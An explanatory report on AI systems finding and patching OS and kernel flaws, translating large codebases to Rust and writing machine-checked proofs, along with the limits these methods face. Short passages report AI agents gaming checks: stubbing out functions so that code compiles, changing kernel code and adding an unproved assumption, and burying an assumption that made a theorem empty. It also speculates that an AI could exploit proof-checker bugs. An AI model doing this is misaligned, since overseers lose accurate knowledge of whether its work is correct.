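DARPA's two-year AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI systems could both find and repair software flaws, with no human help once started. Seven teams competed in the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs written in C and Java, and the teams' systems had to find, demonstrate and patch them during a final that lasted about 143 hours.

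Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first gave the total as 70, then corrected it to 63.

| | Out of 70, as first announced | Out of 63, as corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Found (54) | 77% | 86% |
| Patched (43) | 61% | 68% |

The teams patched 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the flaws they found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) incorrectly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified". In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15.

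Patches had to meet a higher standard than in a benchmark that repeats a single crash. lkmidas, a member of one of the finalist teams, writes in *Two-year Recap* that organisers assessed each patch by hand and tested it with every team's way of triggering the flaw. A patch that blocked only its own team's input could therefore fail.

The systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, down from two hours in the semifinal. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but tasks included more than patching. Carney explains in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that a successful task could also mean demonstrating a flaw, correctly judging someone else's report, or linking a patch to the flaw it fixed. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws patched. That figure overestimates the cost for a single system because several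 teams often paid to find and patch the same flaw.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java programs. They produced patches for 11, all in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws, 12 of which the systems had patched.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the final ranking to reliability and accuracy. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 393 points to the runner-up's 219, and gained most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Theori, which came third, would have come second without the penalties for inaccurate submissions. Another team's system found many flaws but scored poorly on repair because of a bug in the software that submitted its patches.

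About half the planted flaws didn't require advanced methods. An ordinary fuzzer could find 34 of the 63, and Claude Code could correctly patch 33 when given the crashing input. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that did these basic things reliably would have finished in the top three. Language models still helped, since the teams found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. For example, models could work out how to build a valid PDF or spreadsheet that reached the faulty code.

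Patch accuracy varied widely between teams. It was 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for Trail of Bits, the runner-up, but 32% for Theori and 23% for a team called All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain. The two low figures came mainly from bursts of bad patches on one or two programs. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program again, or ask a model to criticise the patch. These checks address the weakness in the invented example, where one test wasn't enough to tell a good patch from a bad one.

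The final didn't measure kernel repair. The Linux kernel was one of five programs in the semifinal, but only lkmidas's team found a flaw in it, and the organisers then dropped the kernel. FreeRTOS, a small operating-system kernel for embedded devices, was in the final only as an unscored target. The scored program closest to operating-system code was systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux machines but runs outside the kernel.

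### Patches that kernel developers accepted

Acceptance by a project's maintainers is better evidence that a repair is correct than a benchmark score, though reviewers make mistakes too. OpenAI's agents proposed patches for the Linux flaws they found, and Linux founder Linus Torvalds sees AI-assisted fixes as increasingly normal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). But a fix that a person wrote with AI help doesn't show what an agent can do alone.

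Google's syzbot is a clearer case because an agent drafts the patches. *syzkaller AI agentic framework and MCP server* (Vyukov, 2026) announced the underlying tools in February, and *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026) describes the process. The agent sends a candidate patch to human reviewers, who reply in ordinary language. It then answers their questions and revises the patch. A reviewer who approves the patch signs it and takes responsibility for it before it goes to the public mailing lists.

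By early August 2026, Linux developers had merged nine of these patches and approved four more. The system was still a proof of concept, and the agent had fixed only a tiny fraction of the roughly 1,500 findings that syzbot reports each year. Many other patches were under review, and Nogikh doesn't say how many the reviewers had rejected, so the agent's success rate can't be calculated.

The link blog skybrian quotes an interview in which Kroah-Hartman recalls an informal trial. He gave an AI tool "a really stupid prompt" and got back 60 problems in the kernel, each with a proposed fix. He judged about two-thirds of the patches right, although they needed cleaning up and better descriptions. The other third were wrong but pointed to more or less real problems.

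Two-thirds is far above the 20% of Live-kBench patches that matched the developers' fix. One reason is that Kroah-Hartman asked whether a patch was right, not whether it matched someone else's. Another is that the tool selected which problems to report. He says in Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026) that AI can already produce dozens of usable patches for "simple little error conditions", such as code that fails to notice when an operation has gone wrong. The cause of such a mistake is usually visible in the code that needs changing, whereas a crash found by a fuzzer may come from code in another part of the kernel, as with the warning from the coverage tool.

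## Can AI rewrite or redesign operating-system code on a large scale?

AI agents can translate programs of half a million lines or more from one programming language to another in days or months, but a faithful translation isn't evidence of invention. The systems code they have invented is much smaller, such as a sorting routine or a rule for assigning jobs to machines.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

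Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. It was originally written in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory by hand, as C does, and it had the same use-after-free flaws as C programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

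The process had four main stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Agents also worked out how long every field of every data structure should stay in memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. One agent wrote each translation, two more looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections.
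3. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and 64 agents working in parallel fixed them.
4. Agents ran Bun's tests and fixed the failures until the whole suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows.

The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, but Sumner said that "absolutely none of it worked yet" at the end of the second stage. The tests were decisive in getting the code to work. On Linux there were more than 60,000, containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they worked on both versions of Bun. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program acts as a specification, which an agent can read when it is unsure what a function should do.

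The agents sometimes met a target without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, much as a plausible patch can pass the tests without fixing the bug. They also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

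Some readers suspected that the agents had passed the tests by changing them. Sumner, posting on a forum as Jarred, replied that the rewrite changed 28 test files but deleted none and removed no checks from existing tests. In one of the changed files, a test gave Bun data nested 25,000 levels deep and expected it to run out of stack space (memory for unfinished function calls) and report an error. The Rust version needed less stack space and handled the data without an error, so the test failed. The old limit was a side effect of the Zig version rather than intended behavior, and the new test uses 200,000 levels.

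### The mistakes that got through

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the translation and broke afterwards. The Bun team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if something that should be true isn't. The Zig version ran this line in every copy of Bun. The Rust equivalent runs only in developers' test copies and is left out of the copies that users get. But the line also registered a file so that Bun could reload it, so in users' copies the file was no longer registered.

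Another regression occurred because an agent filled in a temporary number and noted that a later stage should replace it, but none did. The temporary number reduced how many long file names Bun could keep from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the last Zig version, and it ran 2% to 5% faster in the team's benchmarks. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. Some of these gains came after the translation, when the team used better tools to look for memory leaks. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust allows operations that its compiler can't check. This is mostly because Bun still relies on libraries written in C and C++.

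Whether the job took 11 days depends on what counts as finished. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May but wasn't yet confident enough to release it. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found 2,475 unmerged changes from Bun's automated account in late July. He argued that the reported AI bill of $165,000 left out the continuing cost of testing, staff and more AI. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen listed missed release dates. The first stable Rust version came out on 20 August, 98 days after the merge (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). That release also contained many new features, so the translation can't explain the whole delay.

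Anthropic adopted the Rust version before its stable release. Sumner says that Claude Code has used it since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code in July and found the number of a Bun version that hadn't yet come out.

### GitHub's piecemeal rewrite

GitHub took a more cautious approach to rewriting the runtime of Copilot, its AI programming assistant. The runtime manages an agent's sessions, tools and calls to language models. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, a project he says wouldn't have been affordable before agents.

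GitHub replaced one component at a time in the version it was already shipping, whereas Bun's agents had replaced everything at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 batches of changes, and Engineer's Codex reports 135 releases along the way. If a release broke something, engineers had only a few recent changes to check. But the old and new languages have to work together for months, which requires temporary code to connect them. Sumner had avoided this approach with Bun for that reason.

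| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Lines of Rust | About 780,000 | More than 800,000 |
| Time | 11 days to pass all tests | 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimated time without AI | 3 engineers for a year | A team for one to two years |

The last row is guesswork by the engineers who led the projects, but large rewrites tend to take longer than planned. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how an estimate of nine months can turn into more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old program that the new one then has to match. Agents that finish in days mostly avoid this problem.

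GitHub promoted the Copilot runtime's migration to Rust as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026) argues in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and wrote the code that connects the runtime to other programs. He also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program.

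Neither project produced code that its engineers would find baffling. In a translation, surprising code is usually a bug. Sumner did not expect the Bun experiment to work, so the speed surprised him, but the old and new functions he puts side by side match almost line for line, as he had asked.

### Closer to the operating system

Translating Linux's 32.4 million lines of code at Bun's price per line would cost about $10 million in AI use. Several companies could easily afford that, but finding out whether the new kernel works would be harder than paying for it.

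A good way to check a translation is to run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Willison (2026) quoted a developer who did this in February, after using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to translate parts of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The developer chose what to translate and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. In two weeks they produced about 25,000 lines, and the new version's output was byte-for-byte identical to the old one's. This check works well for code that always produces the same output from the same input. But two runs of the same kernel can legitimately differ because a network message arrived a moment later or another program was using the disk, so a comparison would have to distinguish harmless differences from mistakes.

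DARPA, which ran the AI Cyber Challenge, is also funding a program to translate C code, which operating systems contain, into Rust. The program, *Translating All C to Rust* (TRACTOR), aims to automate the translation and match the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. Barrett-Wilt (2025) reports in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that one team of four universities received $5 million.

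TRACTOR does more than change the notation, because a literal translation of C into Rust is no safer than the original. Suppose two parts of a C program hold the address of the same piece of memory. C doesn't record which part should release it. A mechanical translator can copy both addresses into Rust, but only by using Rust's unsafe features. To write safe Rust, the translator has to work out from the rest of the program which part owns the memory. Bun's agents did this when they studied how long each field should last.

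Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, which describes one TRACTOR project, says that existing mechanical translators produce unsafe, long-winded Rust, while language models used alone make compiler errors and invent things. Galois and its partners plan to combine the two approaches. Compiler errors look less serious after Bun, where agents cleared 16,000 of them. Invented behaviour is harder to catch. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes another TRACTOR project that addresses this problem, through work at Intel on testing at scale whether the C and Rust versions are equivalent.

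A safer kernel wouldn't have to be much slower. The runtime of the OCaml programming language manages memory for other programs, somewhat as a kernel does. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* reports that compiled OCaml programs ran about 5% slower on the Rust version, a smaller loss than the author had expected. Interpreted programs ran 44% slower with standard Rust but 9% faster with some of Rust's experimental features.

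Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has replaced its core utilities with versions written in Rust. These utilities are the basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files, and nearly every Linux user relies on them. The new versions run outside the kernel and are credited to human developers. They are a useful example because outsiders examined the code closely. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that a security firm's audit found 113 problems, and that Ubuntu's publisher, Canonical, disclosed 44 CVEs.

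The problems were all mistakes of logic, and none was a memory-safety flaw, the kind Rust's supporters promise it prevents. The delete command could bypass the safeguard against erasing the entire system, and a small typing error in another command could shut down every program the user had running. Several commands checked a file's location before acting on it, which left a brief gap in which an attacker could swap the file. Canonical kept the old versions of the copy, move and delete commands in its April release because of flaws like these. It switched to the Rust versions in October.

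A line-by-line translation should be less likely than a fresh rewrite to lose the precautions in the old code, but it also copies the old code's mistakes. For example, Bun's agents translated into Rust an error that let the Zig code write one place past the end of a list. Rust's automatic checks turned the silent damage into a crash, which is an improvement, but a crash still interrupts the user.

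The developers of the major operating systems are in no hurry to translate their existing code into other languages. In late 2025 the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" and said he wanted to eliminate C and C++ from the company by 2030. He later explained that this was a research project, and Microsoft said it had no plan to rewrite Windows with AI. Linux and Android are adding Rust mainly in new code. Botmonster Tech reports that memory-safety flaws fell from about 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, and that Google links the fall to new and actively developed code. If most flaws are in recent code, translating the rest may not be worth the risk.

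### What the tests leave out

Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss an old program's hidden behaviour. When a program has enough users, somebody depends on almost everything it does, including things its developers never promised. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese engineer's record of moving to the new Bun, lists four changes that broke working programs. In one, a function that used to return all the waiting data began to return one piece at a time, so a program that called it once lost the rest. These changes may have been deliberate rather than translation errors, but the effect on users was the same. Far more programs depend on a kernel, and many of them are decades old.

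Tests also miss rare timing errors. If a fault appears once in a million runs, a test repeated 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. But if a billion devices each run the code once a day, the fault will appear about 1,000 times a day. Rust's compiler prevents some of these errors, such as two parts of a program changing the same memory at once without coordination. It can't detect when a program wrongly assumes that a file's location hasn't changed since it was checked, which was Ubuntu's problem.

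Different hardware adds more cases to test. Bun's tests passed on Linux almost a day before they passed on Windows, and Bun had only six combinations of operating system and processor to support. The Linux kernel has drivers for thousands of devices, and some of the hardware needed to test them is no longer sold.

Engineers can reduce these risks by continuing to test after the translation. Bun's team now fuzzes its parsers (the code that reads structured text) continuously. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes. GitHub's approach of replacing one component at a time would suit a kernel better than Bun's, because a faulty kernel can stop the whole machine. Mathematical proof could cover untested inputs, if someone can state precisely what the old code was supposed to do.

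### Designs that people did not supply

Inventing a better design is a different problem because there is no old program to copy, so the agent needs another way to tell good code from bad, usually an automatic score.

AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, looked for faster ways to sort very short lists. Programs sort lists so often that small savings add up. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) treated programming as a game in which each move adds one machine instruction and correct, fast code earns points. The system learned by playing, much as DeepMind's earlier systems had learned chess and Go.

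AlphaDev found a routine for sorting three items that used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human benchmark. For five items, its routine had 42 instead of 46. The new code was up to 70% faster on very short lists but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library accepted the code, the first change to that part of the library in over a decade.

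One of AlphaDev's tricks applies when the routine has to find the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. If an earlier step has ensured that B is no larger than C, the smallest must be either A or B, so the routine doesn't need to check C again. Experts had studied the routine for years without noticing this shortcut, though they could understand it in a minute. Like the superoptimizers, AlphaDev combined ordinary instructions in an order that people hadn't tried.

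AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) works on larger programs. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more suggestions. Thompson's circuit evolved through the same basic loop, except that the changes were random instead of chosen by a language model.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. An operating system does something similar when it shares one computer among many programs. A machine can run out of memory while it still has idle processors, or the reverse, and then nobody can use what is left. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each machine a score and sends the job to the machine with the highest:

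score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job needs the same share of each.

For example, suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5, and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free, m is only 0.125, and the score is about −4.9. Under the rule, the job therefore goes to the first machine. The second would have been left with 56 gigabytes of free memory but only 2 free cores.

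Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, compared with the rule it replaced. They first tested it in a simulator built from past workloads, then confirmed the gain in the real data centres. Outsiders can check the rule's logic but not this figure. Google preferred this approach to training a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug a short formula. The new rule improved on one that Google's specialists had written, but it would not have greatly surprised them.

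Researchers have also asked agents to write scheduling policies for Linux. The scheduler is the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next on each processor core. Recent versions of Linux let an administrator load a new scheduling policy while the machine is running. The kernel first checks that the policy can't crash it, and returns to the standard scheduler if the new one leaves a program waiting too long. This makes scheduling unusually safe to experiment with, since a bad policy mostly wastes time.

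In *Towards Agentic OS* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues built a system that lets agents study a machine's workload, write or adjust a policy, and test it before use. It sped up some work by up to 1.79 times compared with Linux's standard scheduler. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the standard scheduler has to work reasonably well for everyone, whereas theirs had to suit only one workload. For one set of batch jobs, the agents chose to start the longest job first, which cut the total time by about 20%. Textbooks have recommended that rule for decades, so the agents did not invent it, though recognising when to use it is a useful skill.

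Mistakes in file systems are more serious, because they can destroy the user's data. *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code* (2025) reports that language models generated a complete file system, called SpecFS, which passed hundreds of tests and matched a handwritten version. The models then added ten features from ext4, the standard Linux file system. The researchers first had to write detailed specifications, including what each part should do and which locks it should hold, so people still made most of the design decisions.

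## What limits would bind even a far more capable AI?

Only two of the commonly proposed limits would bind an AI of any ability. No program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it contains a flaw. Nor can anyone exploit a flaw that doesn't exist, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a flaw is absent. Most other obstacles make an attack take more work without making it impossible, and AI has already sharply reduced that work.

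### Why there can't be a perfect flaw-finder

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly answer, for every program, a yes-or-no question about the program's behaviour, such as whether it ever gives root access to an ordinary account. The theorem applies to any such question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "root", are easier to answer.

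A short argument shows why. Suppose someone had a perfect checker that labelled every program "safe" or "unsafe". A programmer could then write a program that does the following:

1. Run the checker on this program's own code.
2. If the label is "safe", give everyone root access.
3. If the label is "unsafe", do nothing.

Either label is wrong. Nothing in the argument depends on how the checker works, so a superintelligent checker would fail too.

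Rice's theorem rules out a method that judges every program correctly, but an attacker could still succeed on a particular program. Linux's developers did not design it to trick a checker, and an attacker needs only one flaw, which a test run can confirm. OpenAI's agents found 948 exploitable flaws in Linux, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem limits defenders more than attackers, because defenders want to know that no flaws remain.

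The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, doubts that AI changes this fundamentally, since a clever model can't reduce the number of states a system has.

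Formal verification avoids the problem by reasoning about many program states at once, much as a proof can show that any two even numbers have an even sum without adding up every pair.

### What it took to prove a kernel correct

The best-known verified kernel is seL4. It is a microkernel, which keeps only the most basic jobs in supervisor mode and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions). In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the C code behaves exactly as a written specification requires.

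The paper *seL4* uses a small example to show why testing wasn't enough. Some code divides the smaller of two numbers by the larger. Testing it with 4 and 2, then with 8 and 16, runs every line without error. But the code fails on −1 and 0 because it divides by zero. A careful tester would think of that case in a program this short, though probably not in a whole kernel. A proof must cover that case because it has to hold for every possible input.

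The seL4 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract specifies what each system call does but not how. The second is a working prototype in Haskell, a language that suits mathematical reasoning, and the third is the C code. The developers proved that the C code does only what the more abstract descriptions allow, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. The kernel therefore never writes past the end of a list, never uses memory that it has released, and never gets stuck in a system call. The developers found 144 bugs while verifying the C code, after earlier testing and student projects had found 16.

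All this holds only if the assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* are true. The hardware must work as the developers modelled it. About 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and 1,200 lines of startup code must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets can't leak between programs doesn't cover timing, so how long an operation takes might still reveal something.

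The seL4 developers say that no one has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years, but that they have found small defects in every category of code that the proof leaves out. They are describing their own product, but this is the pattern one would expect if the proof works. It also suggests that an attacker would be more likely to find defects in the unverified code.

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* lists the proof at 200,000 lines and the total effort at about 25 person-years, including design and new tools. The team thought it could repeat the work in under 10 person-years.

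### From seL4 to Linux

The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for every line of C. At that ratio, Linux's 32.4 million lines of code would need a proof of about 745 million lines. At 10 person-years per 8,700 lines of code, the work would take some 37,000 person-years. Seidel, in *Fewer bugs*, puts the number of Linux developers at around 5,000, so the proof would occupy all of them for more than seven years. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper about an operating system built on seL4, estimates that verification cost $350 per line. At that rate, verifying Linux would cost over $11 billion.

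These figures are almost certainly too low. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verification research, cites an analysis of the seL4 proofs which found that a proof's length grows with the square of the size of the property it proves. Linux has about 3,700 times as much code as seL4. If it needed a single specification that was also 3,700 times as large, the proof would be nearly 14 million times as long, or about 2.8 trillion lines.

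Dividing the system into modules would help a great deal. If a proof about one module takes one unit of work, proofs about 100 modules take 100 units when done separately, while a single proof about all of them together takes 10,000. The design in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* relies on this and uses seL4 to keep its modules apart. But Linux has nothing to keep a driver from damaging the rest of the kernel, so a proof about one part has to take the others into account.

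The seL4 team designed its kernel to be easy to verify. The original proof covers only a single processor, and the kernel mostly ignores interruptions from devices while it is working. Linux runs on many processor cores at once and accepts interruptions at nearly any moment. Nobody has written a complete specification of what Linux should do.

Finally, Linux changes constantly. Its developers make more than eight changes an hour, by Seidel's figures. Donaldson notes that when the seL4 team added one feature, updating the proof took about a person-year. He quotes a 1979 argument that verification was doomed because real programs change faster than anyone can prove them correct.

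### When agents write the proofs

AI agents have made computer-checked proofs much faster to write. In 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages written for expert readers. A computer-checked proof has to spell out every step, and mathematicians had expected that work to take years, but dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days.

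The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. That is 65 times the length of the seL4 proof. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so that many agents could work on separate pieces.

This works without anyone having to trust the agents, because a proof assistant such as Lean has a small core program that checks each step by fixed rules and rejects any that doesn't follow. Donaldson describes a language model in this role as a tireless but fallible source of candidate proofs. Its mistakes waste time, but they can't make an invalid proof pass as long as the checker works properly.

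The same approach works on operating systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Unlike seL4, xv6 wasn't designed with verification in mind. It runs on several cores, can be interrupted while working, and has its own file system and drivers.

Their proof also covers much of what the seL4 team had to assume, including the assembly code, the startup code and the hardware's tables of which memory belongs to which program. They also proved that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a specified set of errors. In the process, they found ten bugs in the kernel, including one that could let a program run leftover instructions from an earlier program.

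*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a similar project at Microsoft Research. SafeJIT is a small JavaScript engine that generates machine code while it runs, as browsers do. Linux has a component that does the same for small programs loaded into the kernel. Such code is hard to verify because most of it doesn't exist until someone runs a program. Agents wrote both the engine and a proof that it never crashes or accesses forbidden memory, whatever program it receives.

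| | seL4 | xv6 | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 | About 6,500 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million | 485,000 |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 | 75 |
| Effort | About 25 person-years | 2 researchers with agents, 102 days | 1 researcher with agents, 4 weeks |

The proofs were longer but took much less time to produce. Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for their Claude subscriptions, or about 45 cents per line of kernel code. At that rate, the AI bill for verifying Linux would be under $15 million instead of $11 billion. This estimate leaves out the researchers' time, the computers that checked the proof, and everything that makes Linux harder to verify. Even so, money looks like a much smaller obstacle than it was.

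Keeping a proof up to date now takes less time too. For a typical update to xv6, an agent repaired the proof in 35 minutes, and the slowest update took about 12 hours. If every change to Linux took 35 minutes, five agents running continuously could keep up. Linux is thousands of times larger than xv6, so its changes would presumably take longer, but the argument from 1979 is now much weaker.

Agents needed a lot of direction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 6,058 prompts and found that the agents were bad at inventing useful abstractions. For example, when the agents began verifying the file system, they reasoned about individual disk blocks, and their specifications became unmanageably long. They could finish only after the researchers made them reason about files and directories instead. A more capable AI might choose such abstractions unprompted, so this looks like a limit of current models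 rather than of the method.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof checker can't verify that the specification is what people wanted. In the hotel, even if a proof showed that two parties never hold working cards to the same room, a guest could still hold a card to the boiler room.

Misstating the theorem is a much bigger problem for an operating system than for Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what Fermat's theorem means. According to Anthropic's technical report, the only Lean code people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal, and a program then confirmed that it matched the version in Lean's standard mathematical library. The xv6 theorem about what appears on the screen depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and a processor model of more than 21,000 lines. An error in any of them could make the theorem mean something other than what it seems to.

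One of the xv6 theorems did turn out to be empty. Agents had proved that the file system stayed consistent after a power failure, but the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this assumption in one bullet point of a long design document. Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether they could archive the finished projects, and they then had to redo that part.

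Even a correct theorem may guarantee less than a reader expects. A kernel that did nothing would satisfy many safety theorems. SafeJIT's theorem doesn't guarantee that the engine computes the right answers, and the xv6 theorems don't guarantee that one program can't observe another's data or that the kernel will ever respond.

The hardware may also behave differently from the model, as it does in Rowhammer attacks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with a real circuit board, a simulated processor and a software emulator, and found 35 discrepancies. In one, the model assumed that a disk handled requests in the order received, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They also found a bug in the official model of the RISC-V processor design, which let one core accidentally restore memory access that another core had just withdrawn. They corrected both errors, but testing can't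 rule out other differences.

Proof tools can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a proof a few lines long that Lean marked as correct. The proof used a mismatch between a Lean function's formal definition and its compiled version. Given an extremely large position in a piece of text, the formal definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Together, the two results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

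The bug wasn't in Lean's core checker, and the false proof listed an extra assumption that a careful reader could have noticed. Anthropic's proof of the same theorem uses only Lean's three standard assumptions, so it doesn't depend on the bug. Lean's developers closed the issue within five days. Still, an AI with a strong incentive to get proofs accepted might look for bugs like this one. One of the xv6 agents couldn't prove a function correct because of a bug it hadn't noticed, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption.

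### Will Rust protect Linux?

Memory-safe languages offer a weaker guarantee for much less work. Rust's compiler checks every program for certain mistakes before building it. It gets around Rice's theorem by rejecting any code it can't establish is safe, including some that would have worked. Programmers then have to rewrite the code or mark it "unsafe".

The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman argues that Rust will help the kernel withstand the many flaws that AI is finding. According to Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*, he says that Rust catches common mistakes with memory, locks, errors and untrusted data when developers build the kernel, so human reviewers don't have to. His examples include a 15-year-old mistake in the Bluetooth code and a case where "we forgot to unlock". He expects developers to use Rust increasingly for new drivers and other new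 parts of the kernel, but isn't proposing to rewrite all of Linux.

In LWN's *Quotes of the week*, Kroah-Hartman announces the first CVE for Rust code in the kernel, from December 2025. He points out that the flaw could only cause a crash, and that the kernel's C code received 159 CVEs the same day. These counts are weaker evidence of Rust's safety than they seem, because even in June 2026 Linux had about 246 times as much C as Rust. If the two languages had equally many flaws per line, 159 CVEs in C would correspond to less than one in Rust. The flaw's limited severity is better evidence, though it is only one flaw.

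The main counterexample is a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in an unchecked section of a memory-safe virtual machine monitor. Cloud companies depend on such software to separate their customers. Carlini and colleagues report that the flaw let an operating system running under the monitor write to the host's memory. An attacker could easily use it to crash the host and might be able to use it as one step in a larger attack, but the model couldn't build a working exploit.

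A kernel also has to control hardware, so even one written in Rust would need some unchecked code. It would still have places to attack, but far fewer, and defenders would know where they were.

Rust also does little to prevent logic errors, where the code handles memory properly but does the wrong thing. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found many of these, including ways to log in to web applications without a password. It also found a place where the Linux kernel reveals one of its own memory addresses, which helps an attacker get past address randomisation. The kernel reveals that address by design, so a compiler would not treat the code as an error.

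### Access, feedback and isolation

An attacker has to reach a machine before changing what it does. All of OpenAI's Linux exploits, for example, started from an existing account. No amount of intelligence removes this requirement, but greater capability has made it easier to meet. Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD used a 17-year-old flaw and needed only a network connection. Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model to combine several exploits into a web page that let an attacker write to the kernel of any visitor's computer.

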